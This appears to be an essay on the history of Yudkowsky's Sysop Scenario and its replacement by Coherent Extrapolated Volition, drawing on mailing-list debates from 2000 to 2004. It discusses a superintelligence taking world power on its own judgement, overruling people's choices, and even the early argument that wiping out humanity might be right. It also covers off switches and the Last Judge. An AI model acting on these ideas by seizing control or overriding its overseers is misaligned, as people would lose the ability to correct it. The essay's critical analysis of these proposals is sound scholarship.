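Yudkowsky answered that only the correctness of the decisions mattered. He had a point, because people often trust a judge or a doctor without being able to predict every decision. A list of prohibitions written in 2001 would also have been a poor guide to a world of uploads and copies. But a decision can only be correct by some standard. A more intelligent judge will be better at finding out whether a memory is false or an experiment is dangerous. Even if it knew everything about Bradbury's companion, though, it would still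 have to decide whether a wish that her maker designed counts as her own. That decision depends on the judge's values, so a Sysop can be neutral between people only to the extent that its values are.

Yudkowsky wanted those values to come from the mental machinery all humans share for forming moral views, which would help keep out any one programmer's prejudices. This would settle the hard cases only if the shared machinery leads to an answer, and in Bradbury's case Yudkowsky's own answers ranged from "blazingly evil" to entirely unproblematic.

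The best defence of the Sysop is that human law has the same difficulties. Courts must decide when a boxing match becomes an assault, whether a patient was fit to refuse treatment, and how much danger a driver may impose on others. They get some of these wrong, and laws differ from country to country, but hardly anyone thinks we'd be better off without a law against assault. Atkins thought a Sysop would be a clear improvement on the United States, with its "one-size-fits-all laws". A judge who knew the facts, took no bribes and could stop a murder before it happened would be better than any court, even if some of its decisions could still be disputed.

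Yudkowsky also held that disagreement would be tolerable if what any individual stood to gain or lose from the unsettled questions was tiny compared with what all humans would gain. A Sysop could easily meet this standard for most people, because they care far more about an end to murder, disease and old age than about the exact rules for simulated companions.

The companion is in a different position because her whole life depends on those rules, yet a comparison that counted only humans would leave her out. Differences between human laws have sometimes helped people like her. In the 1850s, people whom American law treated as property could escape to Canada, where they were legally free. If the Sysop wrongly decided that a mind was only a program, that decision would apply everywhere.

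## Whether the Sysop was a plan or a forecast, and its withdrawal in December 2001

Yudkowsky and his colleagues would be more to blame for a Sysop's wrong decisions if they were proposing to build one, and their critics assumed they were. Between March 2000 and December 2001, Yudkowsky increasingly described the Sysop as something a Friendly AI might decide to become. He then told the Extropians list to consider the scenario junked, but he continued to defend it.

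### The search for an objective morality

In a March 2000 email, Yudkowsky seemed to treat the Sysop as a plan. He wanted the builders to deploy any Sysop as soon as they had one, and he gave odds on its working. But in the same email he described its rules as suggestions, for use if the AI "fails to discover different motivations". He and den Otter agreed that nobody knew whether a very advanced mind would acquire motives of its own or keep the ones it started with. Yudkowsky hoped it would acquire them by discovering what was objectively right.

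He had believed for years that a superintelligence could do this. In September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Dreams of Transcendence*, wrote that he wanted "To serve the ultimate good", which he hoped would turn out to include endless growth for every human being. He later explained the reasoning behind this belief, and what was wrong with it, in essays for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his argument in 1997 went roughly like this:

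1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't, and nobody knows which.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so it makes no difference what anyone does.
3. That possibility drops out of any calculation about what to do, so we can act as if life has a meaning.
4. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is, so the question is probably too hard for them.
5. We should therefore build a superintelligence to answer it.

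He also replied to people who feared that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the superintelligence.

The arithmetic in the third step is correct. If p is the chance that life has a meaning, the expected value of an action is p times its value in that case, plus (1 − p) times zero. The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which is best. Yudkowsky later noticed that the argument works equally well if every outcome is worth 100 when life has no meaning. The problem is in the first two steps, where "meaning" stands for a reason that would motivate any mind. There might be no such reason, and people might still care about staying alive. Outcomes would then differ greatly in value to them, so the case where life has no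 meaning could still affect which action is best.

Fabulich (1999), a member of the Extropians list, had made much the same objection at the time. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he denied that the only choices were "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all". He wrote that a goal could have value only to the person who held it, and that his own subjective goals were real.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes a similar thought Yudkowsky had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Anyone with that preference had a reason to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support one that respected their preference. So he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give the AI in case it found no objective one. He thought he was fixing a small flaw in an otherwise perfect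 theory.

Yudkowsky was recalling this years later, and he admitted that he didn't fully trust his memories and found his old writings too painful to reread. The emails from March 2000 support his account, though. He told den Otter that his suggestions were meant to give humanity the happiest possible outcome, and that if the AI found no other motivation, nothing could be objectively better. Sayke asked what would happen if the objective goal required the entire solar system to make a special kind of black hole. Yudkowsky answered, "Then we'll all cooperate."

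In March 2000, deploying a Sysop therefore meant starting an AI that would act as one unless it discovered something better to do. Yudkowsky considered giving uploaded humans a long pause before the AI could make this discovery, so that everybody would have some fun whatever the answer was. He wrote that he and den Otter were "fundamentally and mortally opposed", because he would regard the discovery of an objective meaning as good and den Otter would regard it as bad.

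### From instructions to subgoals

By September 2000 the fallback had become the main proposal. Yudkowsky told Leitl that the best world he could attempt to create would come from "building a Sysop instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights". He added no condition about objective morality. This is plainly a plan for programmers to build a Sysop and tell it what to do.

Nine months later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky dropped the idea that programmers would build and instruct a Sysop. He now treated the Sysop as subgoal content, meaning that a Friendly AI would start from basic moral aims, learn the facts, and become a Sysop only if that served those aims. He wrote that the programmers did not "get to decide whether the Sysop Scenario is a good idea", and he called his own expectation of a Sysop "simply my personal opinion".

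Besides a refutation of his arguments about aggressors and hell polises, he named four findings that would count against a Sysop:

- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to depend on a single system.
- It is morally unacceptable to put any one moral rule underneath everything, including this rule.
- The frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh that of people in hell polises.

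The prior decision, whether the first Friendly AI should seek great power at all, also depended on a question of fact. Yudkowsky thought the AI should seek it, but only if he was right that power corrupts only human minds.

He called all four statements factual, and some of them are. Engineers can study whether systems with one controller fail more often, or more badly, than systems with many. But no observation could show that a universal moral rule is unacceptable, and that statement is itself a universal moral rule, so it is unacceptable by its own standard. The comparison of frustrations is partly factual, but someone also has to decide how much annoyance would outweigh torture.

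The finding about trust has a different problem, because the AI would be judging itself. An AI with good motives might conclude that power would eventually change it, and so decline. The procedure would screen out only AIs like this, which people had least reason to fear, because an AI with bad motives would take the power whatever the evidence.

Objective morality played a much smaller part in *Creating Friendly AI*. The paper gave its discovery as one example of a "philosophical crisis", in which an AI finds out something that undermines everything its programmers taught it. The paper defined Friendliness by what humans would regard as benevolent. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers had at least one definite target as long as 95% of people agreed that it would be bad for an AI to wipe out the human species. A clever person might stretch the description of a computer mouse to fit a keyboard,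 but hardly anyone confuses the two. In January 2002, Yudkowsky told a list member that his old FAQ on the meaning of life was "a bit obsolete" in light of the paper, and by 2004 he was calling his early view of morality a huge philosophical blunder.

The move from plan to forecast was smaller than it sounds, because the AI made the final decision in both versions. In March 2000 it could decide against a Sysop if it discovered a moral truth that ruled one out, and in June 2001 if it discovered that a Sysop would have bad consequences.

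Calling the Sysop a forecast also didn't relieve its builders of responsibility. A company that hires a manager because it expects her to close a factory can't disown the closure by saying she made the decision. It has a better excuse if it would have let her keep the factory open, and Yudkowsky did say the choice belonged to the AI. This answers the charge that he wanted a Sysop regardless of the facts, but he still had to justify starting something he thought would probably end in one.

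The institute was meanwhile dropping the word from its publicity. In August 2001, Sandberg warned that opponents could use the scenario to portray transhumanists as movie mad scientists who wanted a computer to rule the world. Brian Atkins replied that the institute had removed nearly all references to it from its website months earlier, and wrote, "The new meme is 'Transition Guide'". His claim about the removal was fairly loose, because *Creating Friendly AI* had come out in June with a section on the Sysop Scenario. Atkins still defended the Sysop in the same email, so at this stage the change was mostly in presentation.

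### Bone's charge of tautology

Atkins stated the new position most clearly on SL4 on 7 December 2001, when he told Bone that "SIAI [the institute] is not about building a Sysop". He wrote that the institute was trying to build a seed AI with a low risk of being unFriendly, and that the AI itself would choose what to develop into. If it stayed Friendly, he argued, it would not choose to become something that wasn't worth the risks. Bone replied, "So you say. IMO, that appears tautological."

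Bone was right about the last of these claims if "Friendly" describes how an AI's actions turn out. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness as actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent. An AI that made a disastrous choice would not meet that definition, so Atkins's claim would be true whatever happened and would therefore offer no reassurance.

The paper's glossary also defined a "perfectly Friendly AI" as one that never makes a mistake, which implies that an ordinary Friendly AI might make one. If "Friendly" means only that the AI has good motives and reasonable judgement, Atkins's claim is no longer a tautology, but it may be false. Such an AI could decide in good faith that a Sysop was worth the risks and be wrong, as in Sandberg's example of a Sysop that runs into something lethal while searching for threats. Atkins could rule this out only by using the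 stricter definition, and he would then have to explain how the institute could build an AI that met it.

His claim that the institute could build a seed AI with a low risk of being unFriendly was falsifiable, and most of *Creating Friendly AI* tried to support it.

Bone also made a broader charge, that Friendliness tried to constrain a superintelligence and dismissed any argument about whether the constraints were desirable or achievable. This was less fair, because Yudkowsky had told designers to assume that force would not hold an AI, and he had listed findings that would count against a Sysop. But Atkins's reply could deflect any of those findings. If Sandberg had proved that a Sysop would be a disaster, Atkins could have said that a Friendly AI would notice this too and choose something else. That defends the institute's project by giving up the Sysop, and it relies entirely on the AI's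 judgement. Bone still called the project "the best shot we've got today" and said he was rooting for the institute until somebody came along with a more pragmatic plan.

### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

The day before that exchange, Yudkowsky had disowned the scenario on the Extropians list. Bradbury had objected to being called a "singularitarian", a word he used for people who valued faster change without considering what it might destroy. He contrasted a future in which everybody evolved as fast as they liked with one in which they needed "overlord(s)" willing to grant favours, and he said he didn't care for "court politics". He had left the Sysop out of his own scenarios and expected criticism for it.

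Yudkowsky told him it was a good call. He wrote, in four lines of capitals, that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, singularitarianism, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. It was one possible outcome under certain assumptions, and he regretted the damage he had done by "blurting out" a description with such an unfortunate name. He had given up on it because it "apparently cannot be explained to a substantial minority of human beings", including some unnamed "Extropian Elders". He compared the problem to an optical illusion, in which a few simple cues make us see a shape that isn't there. He thought some part of the brain made people see the Sysop as a tribal chief. He ended with "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked. Leave the Singularity blank."

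In between, Yudkowsky argued that the scenario was sound. Bradbury's remark about favours assumed that the Sysop would sometimes refuse them, to get something in return or because it enjoyed meddling, and Yudkowsky asked when a law of physics had last decided to interfere with a falling rock. He added that Bradbury could even rewire his own neurons without the Sysop's help, though this would limit his routes to superintelligence. That was a good answer about changes to oneself, which harm nobody else, but the Sysop might well refuse a request that involved another mind, such as Bradbury's made-to-order companion.

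About six minutes later, Yudkowsky sent the list a defence of the scenario that he had written earlier for SL4. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, had asked him to share it. Broderick had been suggesting other names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, but found the idea "rather offensive however it's parsed". Yudkowsky objected that most of these names implied political or moral authority over people. He thought only "Protector" was salvageable, because it left open how the Sysop protected people and why.

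Yudkowsky then compared the Sysop with two alternatives that had no ruling mind for people to fear. In Worley's "Unix Scenario", matter follows fixed rules about permissions, and the process that controls everything isn't conscious. Yudkowsky thought this was easier for people to accept but less plausible. In the second alternative, which he associated with Michael Anissimov, the first Friendly superintelligence quietly adjusts the laws of physics so that nobody can hurt anyone without consent. He asked what difference it made which of these was true, "except to human psychology".

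Unlike a law of physics, a Sysop has to judge each case and might decide to stop being a Sysop, which could make a considerable difference. In August, Atkins had presented its ability to quit as an advantage, telling Sandberg that the AI could change its mind if the arrangement failed. That does make a bad arrangement easier to end, but it also means that people's safety depends on the Sysop's judgement, however little it wants to control them.

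Yudkowsky wrote that the only use of discussing the Sysop was to let people say that there were "no known unsolvable problems between us and the Singularity". A single workable solution would refute an argument that superhuman beings would inevitably destroy one another, even if nobody expected the future to look like that. The Sysop therefore didn't have to be a plan or even a likely forecast, but it did have to be workable, so the objections about undetected faults and undecidable threats still matter. Yudkowsky could fairly say that nobody had proved the problem unsolvable, which is a much weaker claim than saying he had solved it.

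In the same message he called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and left the decision to the first Friendly superintelligence. But a few lines earlier he had written that if unrestricted technology turned out to be dangerous, "we know what to do about it", which again sounds like a plan, at least for an emergency.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky dropped the Sysop as a public picture of life after the Singularity. He kept the argument, since he forwarded his defence of it without changing or retracting anything. He didn't say that a critic had refuted him or that he now thought a Sysop would be wrong. His diagnosis about tribal chiefs fits Bradbury's complaints about overlords and court politics quite well, but it doesn't fit den Otter's fear of a glitch or Sandberg's point about undecidable threats, which both apply even to a Sysop with no wish to boss anyone around.

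It is less clear how likely Yudkowsky still thought a Sysop was. In June he had considered it likely, but "a single possible outcome" fits almost any probability. The date of his decision is also uncertain. He wrote that some readers might already have noticed he had given up, so Bradbury's email may only have prompted him to announce it.

People kept discussing the scenario after the announcement. Bone and Atkins argued about it on SL4 the next day, in a thread called "Sysop yet again". In May 2002 Wei Dai suggested that the Extropians list discuss how a Sysop should allocate resources among its "users". Leitl advised him to estimate first how much computing a Sysop would need and how it would constrain its "serfs". Yudkowsky demanded Leitl's numbers and complained that Leitl had repeatedly failed to justify his claim that even short-term decisions would require detailed models of many people.

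In that email Yudkowsky described volition-based Friendliness and the Sysop Scenario as "both ordinary futuristic scenarios", separate from the principles of Friendly AI. Eleven months earlier, volition-based Friendliness had been his working model of what a Friendly AI should do. If he meant what he wrote, he no longer treated either the Sysop or the rule it would enforce as part of the theory, but he was annoyed and may not have chosen his words carefully.

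## From protected individual volition to coherent extrapolated volition

A few weeks later, on 17 June 2002, Yudkowsky answered a friendlier set of questions on SL4 and wrote that volition-based Friendliness was still the best model of morality he had. He explained that he had at first wanted an AI to appreciate life, truth and joy, but came to think that people could legitimately disagree about these. So he made freedom the central good and treated the others as things that people are free to value.

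Even so, he was "leaning slightly away" from the pure version. He now preferred an AI that respected freedom but also had some moral views of its own, which raised the question of whose views they should be. He ruled out copying the programmers' views because of what he called the Law of Programmer Symmetry, which says that programmers should follow a strategy only if they would be comfortable with a different group following it. He considered a majority vote, but leaned towards giving the AI a "typical" morality chosen from the best ones available. By May 2004, when he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had moved much closer to a vote, though it would count what people would want if they were wiser.

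### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduces the new meaning of "volition" with an example. Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knew could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him lose so that he chooses more carefully next time. The definition explains why giving Fred box A because he asked for it doesn't help him much, but it doesn't settle which of these alternatives is best.

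In August 2001 Brian Atkins described the Sysop Scenario as being about "protecting what you want and how you want to live", meaning what people want now. A Sysop that carried out every permitted command would give Fred box A. By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that even a warning might not be enough. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, Fred ordered it to obey anyway, and the wish killed him, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him. He set a stricter limit on humans overriding each other's choices, because they are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running their lives. If a friend had heard your argument and still disagreed, he thought you should leave it there.

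To find out what people would want in harder cases, the AI would predict how their wishes would change under four conditions:

- They knew more. Fred would pick box B.
- They thought faster, or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and claims that this is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the killing is not part of his volition.
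- They had grown up farther together. The AI would predict how people would influence one another, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

Three months before the paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) had questioned an earlier form of this idea, in which an AI would learn what humans wish they were. Most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, so the AI would presumably adopt it, and Goertzel considered such belief ethically undesirable. He didn't think it would help to ask what wiser people would wish, because somebody would first have to define wisdom. He wasn't sure he fully understood Yudkowsky's theory, so he aimed these criticisms at a similar view that he called "Humane AI".

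Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of defining wisdom was that the AI could work out which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then let the person you had become choose again. This deals with Goertzel's example fairly well. Whether God exists is a question of fact, so if there is no God, believers who knew enough would stop believing. People might still end up with values that Goertzel disliked, but he would then have to explain why his own should take precedence.

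Goertzel proposed an AI that would maximise happiness, growth and choice. He saw that people's wills conflict too often for everyone to have free choice, and in a conflict he would favour the choice that led to more happiness and growth in the universe. This gives a definite answer where the Sysop's rule about consent often doesn't. But it also lets the AI overrule a person's choices for the sake of growth, which many people may not value. Goertzel hoped that a broad group of people, rather than him alone, would choose the AI's principles.

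### Where people's wishes agree

The AI would act on wishes that many people shared after extrapolation. Yudkowsky called this agreement coherence and named three things that weaken a wish. "Spread" means the AI can't predict what someone would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when they would refuse a banana if you gave them one and complain if you didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

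The AI would weigh how strongly people hold a preference as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. He gave no formula, but if the AI simply multiplied numbers by strength, the smaller group would need to care more than six times as much. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

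This procedure differs greatly from an ordinary election. In May 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that "Democracy has known bugs", and in the 2004 paper he identified the main bug as the gap between people's decisions and their volitions. He expected the procedure to become direct voting once people were wise enough for the gap to close.

He had several reasons to expect agreement. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor thinking, which extrapolation would remove. He also thought that opposing groups' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. This resembles his argument about the children and the candy bar, but hatreds cancel only if the two sides are about equal. If 80 people hate 20 others who hate them back, much of the larger group's hatred remains.

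In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that people's volitions would converge. He argued that the AI can only predict a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single thing that humanity wants in all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for some uncertainty and disagreement. He thought it could be enough for "emergency first aid" if an AI were 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of fully extrapolated humanity would agree on something. If even that failed, he said, the AI should shut down safely. But Hibbard pointed out that a shutdown would not stop other people from building a superintelligence by another method. This would leave the danger of a later aggressor AI, which the Sysop was meant to remove.

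Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of training AIs to make people smile, since they might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, yet he wanted the rules to change if people screamed. Hibbard asked why one AI could recognise human emotions if the other couldn't. But an AI can recognise a smile and still manufacture smiles if that is its goal. Using screams as evidence that something has gone wrong is less dangerous than making smiles the goal. Hibbard was right that the paper doesn't explain how to work out a volition from a brain, a step Yudkowsky described as "something complicated".

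### The starting procedure and the place to live

The initial dynamic is the procedure the programmers start the AI with. In Yudkowsky's design, its main purpose is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. The answer might be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all.

In an email of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should ask what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, which is a broader question than what it would want. The AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's. An AI with the separate goal of satisfying people's desires might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. An AI that tried to approximate extrapolated humanity's decisions should do this only if extrapolated humanity would also decide to do it.

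Yudkowsky kept this procedure separate from a Nice Place to Live, his name for a lasting arrangement that people might enjoy. He imagined it having a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for anyone to learn in a reasonable time. One such rule today is that people get older and weaker and then die, and he wanted a better one. He left these ideas out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, humanity might prefer to live some other way, and a rule is harder to remove once it is part of the structure.

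Two days after first writing the paper, Yudkowsky noticed that he had confused the initial dynamic, which was only a starting procedure, with the permanent arrangement people would live under. After correcting this, he wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. If people must compromise on every change, they must also compromise on how to stop compromising, so they may never get rid of a bad arrangement. As a result, the rule that might let a determined 10% hold off a half-hearted 60% might not apply when humanity chose its permanent arrangement, which is when a minority would need it most.

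### The one-way hatch

Many readers on these lists would have preferred an AI that granted each person's own wishes. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad place to start. People can vote through a collective procedure to give everyone a private domain that nobody else may touch, but if they begin in private domains, they cannot change the rules that separate them. He called this "a one-way hatch" and concluded that any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

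The Minimum Living Space illustrates his point. Suppose the programmers set the minimum too low, so that some new citizens lead miserable lives, and nearly everybody comes to think it should be higher. People can give more to the citizens they create themselves, but they can't make one stubborn man do the same, because the rules protect his property from other people's wishes. Under a collective procedure, humanity could raise the minimum for everyone.

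The programmers could allow amendments by unanimous consent, but this would hardly help. Even if only one person in a hundred million objected to a change, there would be about sixty objectors among six billion people, and any one of them could block it. The programmers could instead let a very large majority amend the rules. Yudkowsky would presumably call that a collective procedure, since most people could overrule the rest. This makes his claim nearly true by definition, but the claim still leaves room for a mixed design, in which people have individual rights from the first day and can change them only with difficulty, as under many national constitutions.

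The argument also fits the Sysop of 2001 rather badly. Yudkowsky had told Fehlinger that this Sysop would have chosen its role, so it could correct a bad rule even if the inhabitants couldn't force it to. The one-way argument fits the Sysop he had described in September 2000 much better, which programmers would instruct to preserve individual rights.

### Infants

An individualist start would also require the programmers to decide who counts as an individual and what to do about those who can't look after themselves. Yudkowsky mentioned people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, but his main example was infants.

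A six-month-old girl wants milk, warmth and her mother's face. She doesn't want to learn to talk, go to school or grow up, because she has no idea of these things. Her parents and her genes are directing her towards becoming an adult, but Yudkowsky thought that her mind at that age might not contain this aim. If the AI extrapolates her wishes alone, it may predict a mind that is extremely good at getting milk and warmth and interested in nothing else. An AI that served only her volition would help her become that. Her parents would be horrified, but their wishes wouldn't count unless something in her own volition gave them weight.

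Under a collective procedure, the rest of humanity could insist that an infant grow up before going her own way. About 130 million babies were born in 2004, so children under one made up about 2% of the population and would lose even if they all voted together. Yudkowsky suggested that people might define a range of acceptable minds and require everyone outside it to grow into it, much as a six-year-old might have to reach eighteen before deciding what to become next. He admitted that a thirty-second-century civilisation might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way.

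This is a strong objection to an individualist rule without exceptions, but few libertarians support such a rule. They usually give parents authority over young children, and programmers could do the same. The programmers would then have to decide when childhood ends, what parents may do to a child's mind, and whether the arrangement covers a newly created upload. Yudkowsky didn't want a few programmers to settle such questions permanently. He proposed to begin with the people alive today and let them decide later whether, for example, chimpanzees should become citizens.

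### "Protected memory"

Yudkowsky had once found the individualist answer more attractive. In computing, protected memory keeps programs out of one another's memory. For an uploaded person, it would mean that nobody could touch their mind or surroundings without permission. On 9 June 2002, while arguing with Leitl in favor of a single Friendly superintelligence, Yudkowsky said that a society without protected memory might need very harsh rules to stop people from hurting one another, and that people there could end up with far fewer choices than they would have under the superintelligence.

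In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he "used to be a 'protected memory' libertarian" and had ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch". He had since learned more, thought longer, and become unsure. He no longer found such touches so unbearable, and he feared that eliminating them would destroy a large part of human nature, including some of what was good in it.

He gave no examples of the good part, but one might be a friend who turns up uninvited when you are miserable, or a stranger whose rude remark makes you reconsider your career. If everything needed your permission, you would meet only the kinds of people and ideas you had already decided to let in.

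A libertarian could reply that people who like surprises can give permission in advance. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2001 that someone might agree to live in ignorance of the truth about their world. Advance permission works well for adults, but it doesn't help an infant, who can't give it, or someone who wants company in a world where most people have cut themselves off from others. Yudkowsky also thought it might be good for people to have to care about the course of humanity, "lest the majority someday bite", though this is less appealing to anyone who expects the majority to harm them.

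### Rovner's objection

Christian Rovner, an early reader of the paper, was uncomfortable with two passages. In one, Yudkowsky considered that he might be among the 5% of people whose philosophy led to pure libertarianism, and that he would have thrown away his only chance to free humanity. He responded "the hell with it", since that would still be better than being dead.

In the other passage, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if only 20% of humanity were nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The remaining 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might pass a rule letting people do whatever they liked with their own computing power, including creating and torturing innocent minds. None of the six billion voters would suffer under this rule, so only those who cared about fairness would oppose it. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions, or to make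 sure that they grew up selfish too. He wrote that "this is a real possibility".

Counting votes differently might not help. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses AIs that follow the Condorcet criterion, under which an option wins if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Anything that the same 80% prefer to all the alternatives would win. The rule about tortured minds would also create the hell polis, which the Sysop was meant to prevent but CEV might permit.

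Rovner thought that some things were wrong whatever the majority believed. Yudkowsky asked how an AI would know which things, since it could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believed in them. He also asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky replied that this again started from individualism. When Rovner added that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind".

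The reply is clever, but it treats restricting someone as the same as imposing on him. A rule that stops one man from torturing another restricts the torturer, but most people would say the torturer was the one imposing. Brian Atkins had said much the same in August 2001 about a group trying to overthrow the Sysop. Yudkowsky had a better argument, based on uncertainty. He accepted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to allow any coercion, but said he wasn't sure enough to make the choice for everyone.

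Uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour a vote, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance that individualist rules are right, and that if they are, humanity has a 90% chance of adopting them. Building them in then has a 50% chance of being a mistake, while a vote has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting them. The vote is safer unless wrongly rejecting the rules is more than ten times as bad as wrongly building them in. It could easily be that bad if the majority permitted torture, while wrongly building in the rules led only to a clumsy system of property. But the programmers' rules might also fail to recognise some minds as persons, and those minds could then suffer just as much.

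### The Bill of Rights and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky expected humanity to add a Bill of Rights when it replaced the initial dynamic. He refused to write one himself because he was "not that wise", and guessed that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

He also tested his decision by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who had become capable and cautious enough to build a Friendly AI. He would advise them not to write their own morality into it, because they might be mistaken in ways they couldn't see. They would give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it. This argument, another application of the Law of Programmer Symmetry, is a good reason not to build in disputed opinions. It is a weaker reason to leave out a ban on torturing innocent people, because almost everybody would want the other side to include one.

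Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought he had the authority to lay down commandments for an AI. His rules of March 2000 were only suggestions, but the instructions he planned that September for a Sysop were closer to commandments than his statement implies.

The main protection for a minority would be a person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they couldn't adjust the result to suit themselves. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. If an attempt failed, they might try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but he would allow only about three tries, because with sixteen they could keep going until they found a future they personally liked.

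The Last Judge was a considerable change from March 2000, when Yudkowsky had rejected a programmer override. The judge's job would be difficult, because he thought that something about even a very good future was bound to horrify us. Interracial marriages in 2000 would have disgusted many Americans of 1800, and a judge from 1800 might have vetoed the whole century because of them. A judge today would have to tell moral progress from disaster, perhaps while looking at grieving parents whose infants had gone their own way. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he expected further work on Friendly AI to settle what checks were needed.

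### Whether a vote can be undone

A collective start is supposed to keep humanity's options open, but a vote can also close them. A vote to create private domains is permanent if people can't get from those domains back to a collective procedure. A vote by the 80% to exclude the 20% might also be permanent, because the people most likely to reverse it would no longer count. Yudkowsky even thought humanity's Bill of Rights might bind every later system forever, "even if we change our minds later".

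The programmers' choices could also have permanent effects. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a Nice Place to Live. But by choosing the definition, the programmers would be choosing humanity's future, which he had wanted to avoid.

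Either starting point can therefore lead to an irreversible step. With an individualist start, a few programmers take that step before the AI is running, using what they know at the time, whereas CEV lets extrapolated humanity take it later with much more knowledge. This is an advantage if the extrapolation works, but a subtle mistake in it could leave people stuck with a decision that humanity would never have made, and the Last Judge would have only one chance to notice.

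### What carried over from the Sysop

The word "Sysop" doesn't appear in the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky presented CEV as an update to the part of Friendly AI theory that describes what the AI should do. He credited Egan's *Diaspora* with starting him thinking about volition, and the Sysop Scenario came partly from the same novel. His remark about "protected memory" is also good evidence of a link between CEV and the Sysop Scenario, since he had used that phrase in 2002 to defend putting a single superintelligence in charge of everything.

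The background rules of a Nice Place to Live closely resemble the physics-like rules of the 2001 Sysop, but Yudkowsky didn't say he had taken them from there, so the connection is an inference. He may have left the Sysop out because it had caused so much confusion that he withdrew it in December 2001, or because he no longer thought it relevant.

Volition remained the central idea. Yudkowsky still preferred a few general rules to the management of individual lives, and he still didn't want any programmer's private morality to govern the future. The main changes were these:

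| | Sysop, 2000–2001 | CEV, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose volition counts | Each person's, over his or her own body, mind and property | Humanity's, where people's wishes agree |
| At what depth | What people want now | What they would want with more knowledge and better thought |
| Who writes the rules | At first the programmers, and by 2001 the AI | Extrapolated humanity |
| Harm without consent | The Sysop prevents it | Humanity decides what to allow |

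In December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky repeated that programmers should not build an AI that valued "libertarianism or socialism or making people happy". By then he was open about his own preferences, calling himself strongly individualistic and saying that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He hoped that a superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish when nobody needed it. Apart from the vanishing, this closely resembles the Sysop he had defended in 2001, but he considered himself "barred from programming" it.

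The economist Robin Hanson objected that the wish for an AI to follow the result of a fair procedure was still Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in control of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. That is a good defence of his motives, but the people Hanson had in mind hadn't agreed to let him choose the procedure.

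## Whether a guardian leaves people in charge of their own lives

Even if the superintelligence is loyal and follows good rules chosen by a procedure everyone accepts, people living under it could still lose something. A guardian that reliably gives them good lives may make their own choices irrelevant to how those lives turn out. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009), one of a series of essays about what would make a future worth living in.

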